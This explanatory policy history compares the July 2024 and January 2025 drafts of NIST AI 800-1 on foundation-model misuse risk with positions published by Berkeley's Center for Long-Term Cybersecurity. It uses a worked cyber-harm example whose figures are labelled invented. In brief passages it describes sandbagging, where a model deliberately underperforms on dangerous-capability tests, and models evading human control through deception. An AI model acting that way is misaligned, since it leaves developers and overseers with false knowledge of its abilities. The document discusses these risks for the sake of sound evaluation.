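# Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the NIST AI 800-1 misuse-risk guidance, 2024 to 2026

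## The July 2024 draft and the request for comments

NIST AI 800-1 is draft US government guidance on keeping people from deliberately using powerful AI models to cause harm. The US AI Safety Institute released the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) (the "July draft"), for public comment on July 26, 2024. It issued a revision, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) (the "January draft"), the following January. The public comments on the July draft included one attributed to Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. The question is whether the January draft reflected that comment.

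The author did not read that comment and so attributes no recommendation to it. The evidence comes from the two drafts, the Berkeley researchers' other publications and what other organizations told the institute.

Barrett is a visiting scholar with the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and works mainly on AI standards and catastrophic risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*. Newman directs the initiative, a hub for research on AI's implications for global security, according to CNAS's *Jessica Newman*. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which they wrote with six co-authors, is a manual for developers of large general-purpose models. It builds on an earlier NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, so the group already used NIST's terms.

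### Who wrote the draft, and why

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce and the national measurement institute. It also coordinates the government's standards work with the private sector's, as StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* explains. The AI Safety Institute was a new body within NIST. President Biden had it set up partly to handle the work that his executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department, according to NIST's April 2024 announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director and Paul Christiano its head of AI safety.

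*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines to help developers red-team their models. In red-teaming, testers try to defeat a model's safeguards as an attacker would. The same passage, in section 4.1, also called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety and security of "dual-use foundation models". The July draft responds to that requirement, which was due on July 26, 2024.

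NIST's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, described the draft's contents as "voluntary best practices", so no developer had to follow them. However, section 4.2 of Biden's executive order told Commerce to require companies working on dual-use foundation models to report to the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. A later order rescinded Biden's on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

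### What the draft covers

The institute took its central term, "dual-use foundation model," from section 3(k) of the order. The term means an AI model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, still meets the definition if it has the underlying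 ability.

Within that class of models, the July draft covers misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. This includes existing harms, such as sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults, and possible future ones, such as help with a novel biological weapon. The draft leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination, for which the institute referred readers to other federal guidance. It also leaves out smaller, specialized models, even though people misuse some of those too.

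The guidance also excludes accidental harm, in a single endnote sentence that is easy to miss. It would apply if an extortionist wiped a hospital's records with a model's help, but not if an AI agent wiped them while trying to carry out an ordinary instruction. This exclusion fits a little awkwardly with the order's third example, a model that evades human control, because such a model need not have a malicious user. The institute addressed deception only as something a bad actor might want help with.

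In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, pointed to the need for later guidance on accidents and misalignment (roughly, models acting on goals their developers did not intend). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made much the same request about misalignment in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), while accepting that the document fulfilled its stated purpose. The January draft still excludes these risks.

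The guidance addresses a model's initial developer, because that company has the most say over what the model can do, who gets access and which safeguards protect it. A cloud provider that runs the model jointly with the developer shares some of the developer's responsibility. The July draft also mentions downstream developers, auditors and government agencies, but the institute said they were not the focus.

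### Seven objectives

The body of the July draft consists of seven objectives, with 21 practices spread among them.

| Objective | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | Lists who might misuse the model and how, estimates the impact, and forecasts the model's abilities before building it |
| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Decides how much risk is unacceptable and draws up a roadmap for staying below it |
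| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | Estimates the chance of theft and secures the model to match |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests the model's dangerous abilities and has red teams attack its safeguards |
| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deployment | Adds safeguards and decides whether, and how widely, to release |
| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse | Monitors use, responds to incidents, protects internal whistleblowers and outside researchers, and pays bounties for reported flaws |
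| 7. Provide appropriate transparency | Publishes regular reports and shares incidents with public databases |

Each objective states an outcome to aim for and lists practices, which are suggested ways of achieving it. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to do it well, and with documentation, which is information the developer could share with the public or selected parties to show whether and how it carried out the practice. For example, Practice 2.1, under Objective 2, is to identify a level of misuse risk that the organization considers unacceptable. Its five recommendations include defining a threshold for each kind of threat and weighing the model's benefits against its risks. The only documentation item is the thresholds themselves.

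A developer could substitute a different practice, but the institute wanted a similar amount of documentation and a reason to think the substitute would work at least as well. This was a "comply or explain" approach, except that nobody had the power to demand the explanation. The closest thing to a check was Practice 7.2, under which the developer would regularly report on its risk management to people who were independent of it and free to disclose its failings.

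The wording of the recommendations also varies in strength. Some are plain instructions ("define", "verify"), and others begin with "consider". In the example below, the recommendation on the threshold is a plain instruction, while the one on the margin of safety begins with "consider".

### A worked example

The July draft has no numerical example, and the institute did not prescribe a formula. The case below follows one threat through the main practices, and **every figure in it is invented**.

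Under Practice 1.1, a developer planning a new model writes a threat profile that describes who might misuse the model, for what task, and how harm would follow. For example, a profile might list criminal groups seeking money as the actors, extorting mid-sized companies by breaking into their systems as the task, and offensive hacking as the ability of concern. A hostile government using the same ability would need a separate profile, as the January draft makes explicit.

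In Practice 1.2, the impact assessment, the developer estimates how often criminals would try to misuse the model and how much it would help them compared with the tools they already have. The second estimate is the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds. The developer also considers defenses that would stop the harm no matter how cheap the attack became.

To put numbers on this, the example borrows a method published later, in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They treat the risk of a given kind of attack as a combination of four factors and express the result as expected economic damage per year. In its simplest form:

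expected yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per success

Without the model, say, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of harm. The developer forecasts, from the record of similar existing models, that with the new model and no safeguards, 60 groups would each make 25 attempts a year and succeed 4% of the time. That gives 1,500 attempts, 60 successes and $60 million of harm, so the model would add $40 million a year.

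A risk threshold (Practice 2.1) is a level of risk that the developer decides in advance to treat as unacceptable. The institute cited Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) at this point. The paper illustrates a similar threshold, under which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given amount. In this example, the developer decides that the model may add at most $15 million a year in damage. The forecast is far above that, so the developer will have to add safeguards, change its plans or stop.

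Once the model exists, the developer tests it (Practice 4.1). It may start with low-cost automated tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The July draft cites Berkeley work for this recommendation. If those tests are inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves on to slower, more realistic ones. It should also try to get the best performance it can out of the model, since attackers will. Here the realistic tests suggest a 3% success rate instead of 4%. Expected harm falls to $45 million, $25 million of it added by the model, which is still too much.

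So the developer adds safeguards and hires an outside red team to break them (Practice 4.2). The team gets useful help from the model in 40% of its tries, but it had only two weeks, while criminals will have months. The institute wanted developers to account for such gaps explicitly, so the developer raises the figure to 50%. If the added harm shrinks in proportion, which is a generous simplification, $12.5 million of the $25 million remains. Under the draft's terms, the developer cannot claim that misuse is unlikely, because that claim requires a well-resourced red team to have failed. It can claim only that the remaining risk is under its threshold.

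In Practice 5.3, on the decision to deploy, the institute suggested that developers consider leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the most they will tolerate, with a larger margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Attackers keep learning after release, so an estimate made on launch day can go out of date. Our developer picks a margin of $5 million, which means it will release only if the estimate is $10 million or less. General release exceeds that limit, but release only to vetted customers, which the developer estimates at $8 million, falls within it.

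| Stage (all figures invented) | Expected yearly harm | Added by the model | Within the $15m threshold? | Within $10m, after the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | $20m | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Forecast before training | $60m | $40m | No | No |
| After capability tests | $45m | $25m | No | No |
| General release with safeguards | $32.5m | $12.5m | Yes | No |
| Vetted customers only | $28m | $8m | Yes | Yes |

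The margin matters when the estimate is too low. If the true added harm is 30% higher than the developer thinks, general release would add about $16 million and exceed the threshold without anyone noticing. The restricted release would add $10.4 million and stay under it.

Numbers like these are not yet very reliable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. When they asked nine cybersecurity experts to assess one of their scenarios, the estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than the estimates of probabilities. Because of the same weakness, Koessler and colleagues had earlier recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help decide which model abilities should trigger extra precautions, and then rely mainly on those ability limits, which are easier to test.

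In the July draft, the developer chooses the $15 million figure and may revise it as circumstances change, including when it expects larger benefits from the model. If the developer in our example had raised the figure to $20 million, general release would have passed with the full margin intact, even though the test results were the same. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate parties to set such limits. A non-regulatory agency could hardly set them in a voluntary document, but without them the strictness of the whole procedure depends on a number the developer chooses for itself. Under the January draft, the developer instead matches risk mitigations to the abilities it expects the model to have, and considers its own risk tolerance as part of that process.

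### The request for comments

NIST published the formal invitation, *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), in the Federal Register on August 8, 2024. It repeated the July announcement's deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on September 9, 2024, 45 days after the draft came out. NIST warned that it might not consider late comments. It did not accept confidential submissions and said it would post all relevant comments that arrived on time. Several organizations dated their comments September 9, including MIRI and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, whose letter is titled *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024).

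NIST invited comments on every aspect of the draft and added five optional questions. It asked what practical obstacles developers would face, and how the guidance could better reflect differences between kinds of release and between text, image and audio models. It also asked how to incorporate real-world monitoring properly into risk assessment, how developers could document their work usefully without exposing trade secrets, and how to help developers and their outside partners manage misuse together. NIST did not ask whether the guidance should extend beyond misuse, so commenters who wanted it to cover accidents had to raise the subject themselves.

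## What the Berkeley researchers had argued in their published work

Barrett, Newman and their colleagues had been commenting on NIST's AI work for almost three years when the July draft came out, and they had published longer papers on many of the same subjects. Those papers show what the group thought, but not what it included in its comment on the July draft (the "filing"), because people who write to an agency usually raise only a few of their points. Some of the group's most detailed work on these questions also came out after the comment deadline.

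### Comments on NIST's risk framework, 2021 and 2022

NIST started developing its AI Risk Management Framework in 2021. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. Its four functions are Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks), Measure (assessing them) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). In September 2021, the Berkeley researchers asked NIST to address society-wide harms, including global catastrophes. They also warned that developers who assess only the intended uses of a system will miss important risks.

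NIST was open to covering catastrophic risks but wanted guidance that developers could act on. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) therefore drafted passages for NIST to use, assuming that the agency might lack the resources to write them itself. They required each passage to stand alone, so that NIST could reject one without losing the others. Developers also had to be able to document that they had followed a passage, even where nobody could yet measure the risk it addressed.

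To rate how bad an impact could be, Barrett and colleagues adapted the scale in an existing NIST guide to risk assessment, adding factors that could lead to catastrophe for society. One danger they considered was correlated failure, in which a single flaw in a model could hit all the hospitals, banks and power companies that build on it at once. They also argued that voluntary guidance is useful because insurers or courts may expect a company to show that it made reasonable use of NIST's guidance, and governments sometimes turn such guidance into binding rules.

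The group's fourth comment on the framework, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), contains line-by-line requests. NIST published the final framework four months later, in January 2023. The table compares some of the requests with the final wording, as Barrett and colleagues quote it in their later profile.

| What the group asked for in September 2022 | What NIST published in January 2023 |
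|---|---|
| Keep the statement that development and deployment should cease where catastrophic risks are present | Kept, with small changes of wording |
| Measure all identified risks, not only the most significant | Partly: developers choose measures for the risks they have listed, "starting with the most significant" |
| Plan responses to all identified risks | No: the passage covers risks "deemed high priority" |
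| Stop implying that a system has a single use, and look for beneficial uses beyond the intended one | Yes: the passage now covers "intended purposes" and "potentially beneficial uses" |
| Make misuse and abuse cases a clearer part of identifying impacts | Not in the wording of either passage the group named |
| Refer to the product "to be deployed", so that testing clearly comes before release | Yes, in a passage that now concerns validity and reliability |

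NIST had taken up some of the group's earlier suggestions and passed over others. The matches are weak evidence that the group influenced NIST, because other commenters may have asked for the same things. The closest match, on halting, is a sentence that NIST had written itself and the group had only asked it to keep. The row on misuse shows that NIST left the topic out of those two passages, but eighteen months later misuse was the whole subject of AI 800-1.

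### Version 1.0 of the profile

The 2022 paper also proposed a general-purpose AI supplement to the framework. The group later wrote this supplement as a profile and released version 1.0 in November 2023, eight months before the July 2024 draft. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) condensed the profile into nine minimum practices in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*

Under these, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, identifies reasonably foreseeable misuses and has red teams look for dangerous abilities. It tracks important risks even if it cannot yet measure them, and it reports its findings to regulators, users and the companies that build on its model. It revisits all of this at each "go/no-go" decision on a major stage of development or deployment. Each task falls to the companies with the information and ability to do it, which for many early risks means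 the model's original developer.

The July draft has much the same structure, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since Barrett and colleagues noted that leading companies had already begun red teaming and adopting policies for scaling up their models responsibly. The two documents also differ greatly in scope. The nine practices cover correlated failures, unexpected behavior and badly specified objectives as well as deliberate misuse, while AI 800-1 leaves accidents out.

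The group tested the profile by applying it retrospectively to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated each developer's fulfillment of each practice as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they could not find enough information. They relied only on public documents, so a low or unclear rating could reflect poor disclosure as easily as poor safety work. The exercise shows why the group cared about documentation, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a developer followed voluntary guidance.

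The group did not think voluntary guidance was enough. Barrett and colleagues pointed to the leadership crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 as a sign that commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. They wanted lawmakers to make risk-management standards mandatory for developers of these models and to give regulators the power and money to enforce them. Barrett, Newman and Brandie Nonnecke called for the same measures from US and EU policymakers in a policy brief, which CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards* summarizes. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it could not have imposed such requirements through AI 800-1.

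### The response on the executive order

On February 1, 2024, the group answered a NIST request for information about the agency's duties under Biden's executive order. The request covered section 4.1, the part of the order that led to AI 800-1. NIST therefore had the group's views on closely related questions almost six months before the July draft.

In *Response to NIST Request for Information Related to the AI Executive Order*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2024) gave most space to models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Once a developer releases them, it cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them, and malicious users can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

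The researchers proposed staged release, an approach they took from version 1.0 of the profile. The developer first offers the model through a service it controls and watches for harm. It releases the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and it has enough confidence in its risk management. The most capable models get the longest and deepest testing. The researchers favored this approach because the developer can withdraw the model during the trial period but not once the weights are out.

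However, a trial period without incidents is limited evidence, because it shows what people did with the model while the safeguards were in place, and the main worry about open weights is that people will remove them. The group also did not say how long a "sufficient" period is. It acknowledged that openness has benefits, such as letting more people review a model, but argued that developers could get many of these benefits in other ways, for instance by publishing the weights of smaller, less capable models.

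The response also addressed sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, a harm that the July draft later covered. Barrett and colleagues cited an estimate that pornography makes up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people targeted in it are women. They expected watermarks and labels to do little about this, and instead recommended fast removal by online platforms, redress for victims and criminal penalties. Platforms and legislators would have to carry out most of these measures, so guidance for model developers could address only part of them.

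Finally, they urged NIST to write for the companies that create foundation models. Rules aimed at particular end uses, such as medical software, can miss problems that arise early in development, when only the original developer can fix them. The July draft addresses the original developer for similar reasons.

### "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often"

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, a paper that Barrett, Newman and colleagues published in May 2024, is the clearest documented link between the group and the July draft. The institute cited it in endnote 23, which is attached to the recommendation that developers start with cheaper tests.

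The paper compares two ways to test whether a model could help someone prepare a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attack. The first is an open benchmark, a fixed set of published questions and answers. It costs little to run, but its accuracy is limited because its writers have to leave out security-sensitive details. The second is a closed red-team evaluation, in which experts on weapons or hacking probe the model in private. It costs much more but is more accurate, because the experts can use those details.

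The group proposed combining the two:

1. Researchers with access to a range of advanced models put all of them through both kinds of test.
2. They check how closely the two sets of scores correlate.
3. If the correlation is strong, developers run the benchmark often while building a model, as a quick measure of its potential for harm.
4. When a model scores high, the developer brings in the experts for a deeper evaluation.

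The last two steps depend on the second. If the models that do well on the published questions also give experts the most help, a developer can use the cheap test to decide when to pay for the expensive one. The group expected a substantial correlation, but the paper only proposes a way to check. Even if existing models show a correlation, it might not hold for a new model with unusual abilities.

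The group recognized that a developer could manipulate the benchmark by putting a version of its questions into the training data, so that the score no longer reflected what the model could do. The most serious error is a low score for a dangerous model, because then nobody calls in the experts. The July draft is a little more cautious, since an inconclusive result also warrants deeper testing.

The citation shows that the institute knew this work before the filing existed. So if the January draft keeps the advice to test cheaply first, that is not evidence that the filing had any effect.

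### Work published after the comment deadline

Barrett and colleagues published version 1.1 of the profile in the same month as the January 2025 draft, four months after comments closed on the July draft. In it, they cited the July draft as a resource for developers, including its objectives on measuring misuse risk and responding to reports of misuse. They also recommended its lists of suggested documentation.

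Version 1.1 covers in detail several matters that are also in the July draft. Under the profile, a developer's thresholds should rule out risks that have a substantial probability of severe or catastrophic outcomes and that it has not adequately mitigated. A threshold can be a number or a description, and it should reflect what society regards as unacceptable as well as what the company can tolerate. For example, a developer should not build or deploy an AI agent that can manipulate people well enough to cause physical or psychological harm if there is a substantial chance that the agent will not follow human intentions and no adequate way to prevent or detect this. The profile also repeats NIST's statement from the 2023 framework that work "should cease in a safe manner" when risks are unacceptable.

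The group also suggested that developers consider a margin of safety. In the July draft, the institute had measured the margin from the estimated risk, while Barrett and colleagues measured it from the "worst plausible system failures". In the invented example of the hacking model, release to vetted customers passed on an estimate of $8 million, but it would fail if the worst plausible figure were above the $10 million limit. A developer could cancel out the effect of this stricter starting point by choosing a smaller margin.

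Version 1.1 recommends red teaming by outside testers who are independent enough to give a relatively unbiased view. They should test the model early, before further training adjusts its behavior, and again in its final form. If the developer plans to release the weights, the testers should also check whether the safeguards would survive an attacker's retraining. This partly fills the gap in staged release, because it tests the model under conditions that a trial period does not reproduce.

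Under the profile, developers should also increase computing power in small steps, for example no more than threefold at a time, and test after each step. A 100-fold increase would take at least five steps, since four would allow only an 81-fold increase. Barrett and colleagues quote advice from the AI company Anthropic that experts need to spend 100 hours or more with a model to understand its abilities in a given field. Full expert testing at all five steps would therefore take at least 500 hours per field, which helps explain why the group wanted a cheap test to run first.

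Version 1.1 covers sandbagging, a weakness of cheap tests, at greater length than version 1.0 did. A model sandbags when it underperforms on a test of its dangerous abilities, which could produce a misleadingly low score and stop a developer from calling in experts.

Version 1.1 keeps staged release for models at or near the frontier and adds emergency shutdown procedures, such as a direct line to the data center's operator. The group cited xAI's model Grok-1 as an example of staging, since xAI first offered it in a restricted form and released the weights later. The group said it did not know what safety testing xAI had done in between, so xAI may have staged the release without adequately testing the model.

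The group's longest treatment of thresholds is *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), published as a working paper in November 2024 and revised in February 2025. Newman is one of the revision's five authors. Barrett did not co-write it but took part in the workshops that informed it. The revision cannot have influenced the January draft, which appeared before it.

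Raman and colleagues advise developers to compare a model's risks with an appropriate base case to tell a minimal increase from a substantial one. In other words, they advise assessing marginal risk. They also recommend wide consultation on thresholds and discuss how governments could write them into regulation, whereas the July draft leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. They accept that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They still prefer to set "good, not perfect" thresholds now, and to err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

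The group also broadened its scope between the two versions. The working paper had defined intolerable risks by the abilities that malicious users could exploit. After feedback from a December workshop, Raman and colleagues added harms that need no malicious user, such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They argued that continuing to focus on the misuse of advanced abilities could draw attention away from hazards that AI already poses.

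## What changed in the January 2025 draft

The institute released the draft on January 15, 2025, and invited comments until March 15. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society had commented on the July draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST listed five main changes: an appendix on measuring misuse risk, further appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, adjustments for developers of open models, and advice for other companies in the AI supply chain.

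The document grew from 22 pages to 64, mostly because of the appendices. It kept the seven objectives but has 20 practices instead of 21. NIST did not list several changes to the practices, including looser wording on risk thresholds, canceled releases, outside red teams and accountability. Those changes mostly move the guidance away from the Berkeley group's published positions, though many of the additions bring it closer.

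Neither kind of change is strong evidence that the filing influenced the draft. The institute had many other comments to weigh, and a presidential memorandum of October 24, 2024, which the January draft cites in its introduction, had told it to issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks. The comparison below uses Berkeley work from 2025, so it can show agreement but not influence.

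### Thresholds and the decision to release

Practice 2.1 of the July draft had developers set a risk threshold for each threat profile. The January draft replaced those thresholds with mitigations matched to the abilities the developer expects the model to have. In the invented example of the hacking model, the developer would no longer have to write down its $15 million limit. It might instead write that only vetted customers will get access if the model can break into company networks unaided. The institute still wanted developers to consider their risk tolerance, but no longer asked them to state one for each threat.

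Koessler and colleagues had also favored limits on a model's capabilities for practical reasons, but wanted risk thresholds to inform them. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and note that companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability limits. They add that these limits still imply a tolerance for risk, but less openly. A developer following the January draft can set capability limits without basing them on an explicit risk threshold. The institute no longer cites Koessler and colleagues' paper.

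This moves away from the group's position that developers should set thresholds in advance, but the new documentation moves closer to what the group recommends. The developer now records the criteria it used to choose its mitigations and explains why they are adequate. Barrett and colleagues similarly want developers to document the options they considered and the reasons for their choices. An outsider would learn more about the developer's reasoning but less about how much risk it accepts.

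In July, the institute asked developers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks when setting thresholds. In January, it instead asked them to consider the costs and benefits of the mitigations, so a developer might reject a safeguard because it costs too much. Raman and colleagues would allow trade-offs at lower levels of risk, but they think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk.

The January draft brings thresholds back indirectly, by suggesting that developers align their transparency reports with existing commitments, including those from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Raman and colleagues recount that sixteen companies promised there to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. A company that signed and followed the draft's suggestion would presumably report on its thresholds, but other developers would have no such promise to report on.

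The new margin of safety looks like a technicality, but it matters more because of the change to Practice 2.1. In July the margin lay between the estimated risk and the most the developer would tolerate. In January it lay between the estimated risk and the risk the developer anticipates in the real world. The hacking example shows the difference:

| Release option (all figures invented) | Estimated added harm | July method: is it within $15m minus a $5m margin? | January method: estimate plus a $5m margin | Is that within $15m? |
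|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | $12.5m | No | $17.5m | No |
| Vetted customers only | $8m | Yes | $13m | Yes |

The two methods give the same answers if the developer has a limit to compare the estimate with. Without a limit, the developer can use the January margin to correct the estimate but not to decide whether to release the model.

The January margin brings the guidance closer to the group's position on uncertainty but further from it on having a fixed limit. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could check whether the upper end of its estimate, and not only the average, falls below the threshold. But they would also set the threshold conservatively, and suggest a limit about halfway to human expert ability for a model with downloadable weights.

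The change to Practice 5.3 was clearer. In the July draft, a developer that could not justify a release was to decide whether to modify, delay or cancel it. The January draft removed the option to cancel. The institute made a similar change in Appendix B, its list of example safeguards. The last entry still begins "Stop developing a model", but its most drastic option changed from not developing the model at all to delaying it.

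These edits move the guidance away from the group's request for a "go/no-go" decision at each major stage. The gap is narrower than it first appears, because under the passage Barrett and colleagues quote from NIST's 2023 framework, work should cease "until risks can be sufficiently managed", which also describes a pause. The institute recommended using that framework alongside the January draft, so the framework's firmer advice still stood, but a developer could satisfy the new wording with a week's delay.

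### Marginal risk and its baseline

The July draft already recommended that developers compare a model's help with what other tools offer. The January draft makes that comparison part of its scope, which covers "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" relative to a baseline that includes existing AI models and other digital tools.

Raman and colleagues also recommend measuring marginal risk, but they object to using existing models as the only baseline. Suppose each new hacking model adds $14 million a year in damage, just under the $15 million limit, and earlier models stay in use. If every developer measures from the previous model, five successive releases pass, and yearly damage rises from $20 million to $90 million. If developers instead measure from the tools that existed before the first model, the second release fails, because the two models together add $28 million.

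Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and say it is worst for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw. The opposing argument is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is free to download. The institute did not say which date or set of tools a developer should measure from, or how to add up the effects of successive releases. Its change brings its method closer to the group's but does not resolve the slippery slope problem.

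### Open models and staged release

A new entry in Appendix B, on releasing a model in stages, matches the group's earlier work more closely than any other addition. The institute suggested that developers consider offering a model through an API, which they control, before releasing its weights. The group had proposed this to NIST in February 2024. The July draft had suggested widening a model's audience gradually, but not offering API access before releasing the weights.

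The institute's wording on staged release is weaker than the group's. Barrett and colleagues say that developers planning to publish weights should first use a staged release, while the institute only lists it among examples to "consider". The similarity is also weak evidence that the institute borrowed from the group, since staged release had other advocates. Both drafts cite Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) on gradual expansion to wider audiences.

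The cyber appendix adds a reason for staged release that is largely unrelated to testing. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can give it to verified defenders first, so that they can fix some of the flaws before attackers find them. The institute warned that this provides limited protection, because organizations are often slow to install fixes and many old systems can no longer receive them.

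Other edits made the guidance easier for open developers to follow. The institute warned in Practice 5.1 of the July draft that sharing weights can significantly limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The January draft has a narrower warning, in Appendix B, that developers can do little to recall or restrict weights once they are widely available. The institute also added "if necessary" to the objective on protecting models from theft, a sensible change for developers that plan to release their weights.

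For developers that do keep their weights secret, the institute retained the advice to "adjust or halt" development until they have the risk of theft under control. It dropped the separate practice of comparing that risk with the developer's tolerance before building a more capable model, which reduced the total number of practices to 20. Developers would now halt when they learn that the risk has increased. That could happen later than a planned check, so the change moves slightly away from the group's preference for decisions before each major stage.

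### Outside scrutiny

In the July draft, the institute told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them. In the January draft, independence became one factor to consider in choosing a team, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. A developer could now use its own employees if it thought they were the most likely to break the safeguards. Employees may well know the model best, but they have a conflict of interest because they work for the company that wants to release it.

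The institute also removed the rule that a developer could call misuse unlikely only if a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. Both changes move the draft away from the position of the group, which recommends independent testers and lists independent auditing among its main controls.

Practice 7.2 changed even more. In the earlier draft, the institute recommended that developers report regularly to independent people who could publicize the developers' failings. It replaced this with sharing information among developers, customers and others in the supply chain "to advance the science of AI safety".

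A new item under Practice 6.3 of the January draft suggests that a developer write a summary of possible deficiencies in its risk management "for internal use". Information that might once have reached an independent critic could now stay inside the company. Barrett and colleagues want developers to report to the companies that build on their models, so the draft's wider sharing brings it closer to their position. But they also want reports to reach regulators and affected communities. Because the guidance is voluntary and nobody enforces it, losing the independent audience is the more important change.

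The institute still recommended that developers promise not to sue outside researchers, or restrict their accounts, if the researchers act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. Researchers could therefore still probe a released model with that protection, but they would have less chance of learning how the developer decided to release it.

### How to measure misuse risk

Appendix C sorts tests by setting, grading method, how much the model does on its own, whether the result is meaningful by itself or only in comparison, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. The tests range from fixed questions with known answers to laboratory experiments in which novices try to carry out a procedure with the model's help.

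Appendix C justifies cheap tests differently from the Berkeley group's 2024 paper. The Berkeley researchers hoped that scores on cheap and expensive tests would be correlated. The appendix's argument is that if a model fails a task that experts consider much easier than the misuse in question, it will probably fail at the misuse too. This argument doesn't require a correlation study, but a model that passes the easy test may or may not be dangerous, so the developer still needs the expensive one.

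That limitation matters most in biology and chemistry. In Appendix D, the institute reported that leading models often match human experts on the easier tests, so those tests are often of limited use. If nearly every advanced model passes the cheap test, experts still have to test nearly all of them, and little money is saved. The institute kept its advice to start with cheap tests, which still makes sense for weaker models.

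Appendix D also has something close to the group's correlation check. It recommends comparing experts' grades with the results of "uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. It suggests designing automated tests around the abilities that mattered in laboratory studies. Where results conflict, it advises developers to err on the side of caution, as Raman and colleagues also advise when data are scarce.

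One of the appendix's shortcuts is less cautious. Suppose laboratory studies show that model A gives substantial help with making a virus, and model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory work. The institute said a developer might then conclude that B's risk is manageable. But B could be much less helpful than A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more reassuring if A were known to be safe.

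Neither draft mentions sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that tests can miss dangerous abilities, but it attributed this to weak testing, such as when testers lack the tools or time attackers would have. The Berkeley center recommends checking for both problems.

The cyber appendix supplies some of the arithmetic that the July draft lacked. A model can raise the harm from cyberattacks in three ways: by letting each attacker attempt more attacks, by making attacks more likely to succeed, or by bringing in more attackers. These correspond to three of the four factors in the formula for the hacking example. In the institute's illustration, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time:

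time per attack = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 of the original

attacks in the same period = 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times the original

added risk = 1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline

On the example's baseline of $20 million, that adds $5 million a year. The institute cautioned that real effects are unlikely to be so simple. The figure could be lower if each additional target is harder to break into than the last, or higher if cheaper attacks attract more criminals. For rare disasters, it suggested multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. The Berkeley group also favors estimating likelihood and impact where possible, so this change brings the draft closer to its position.

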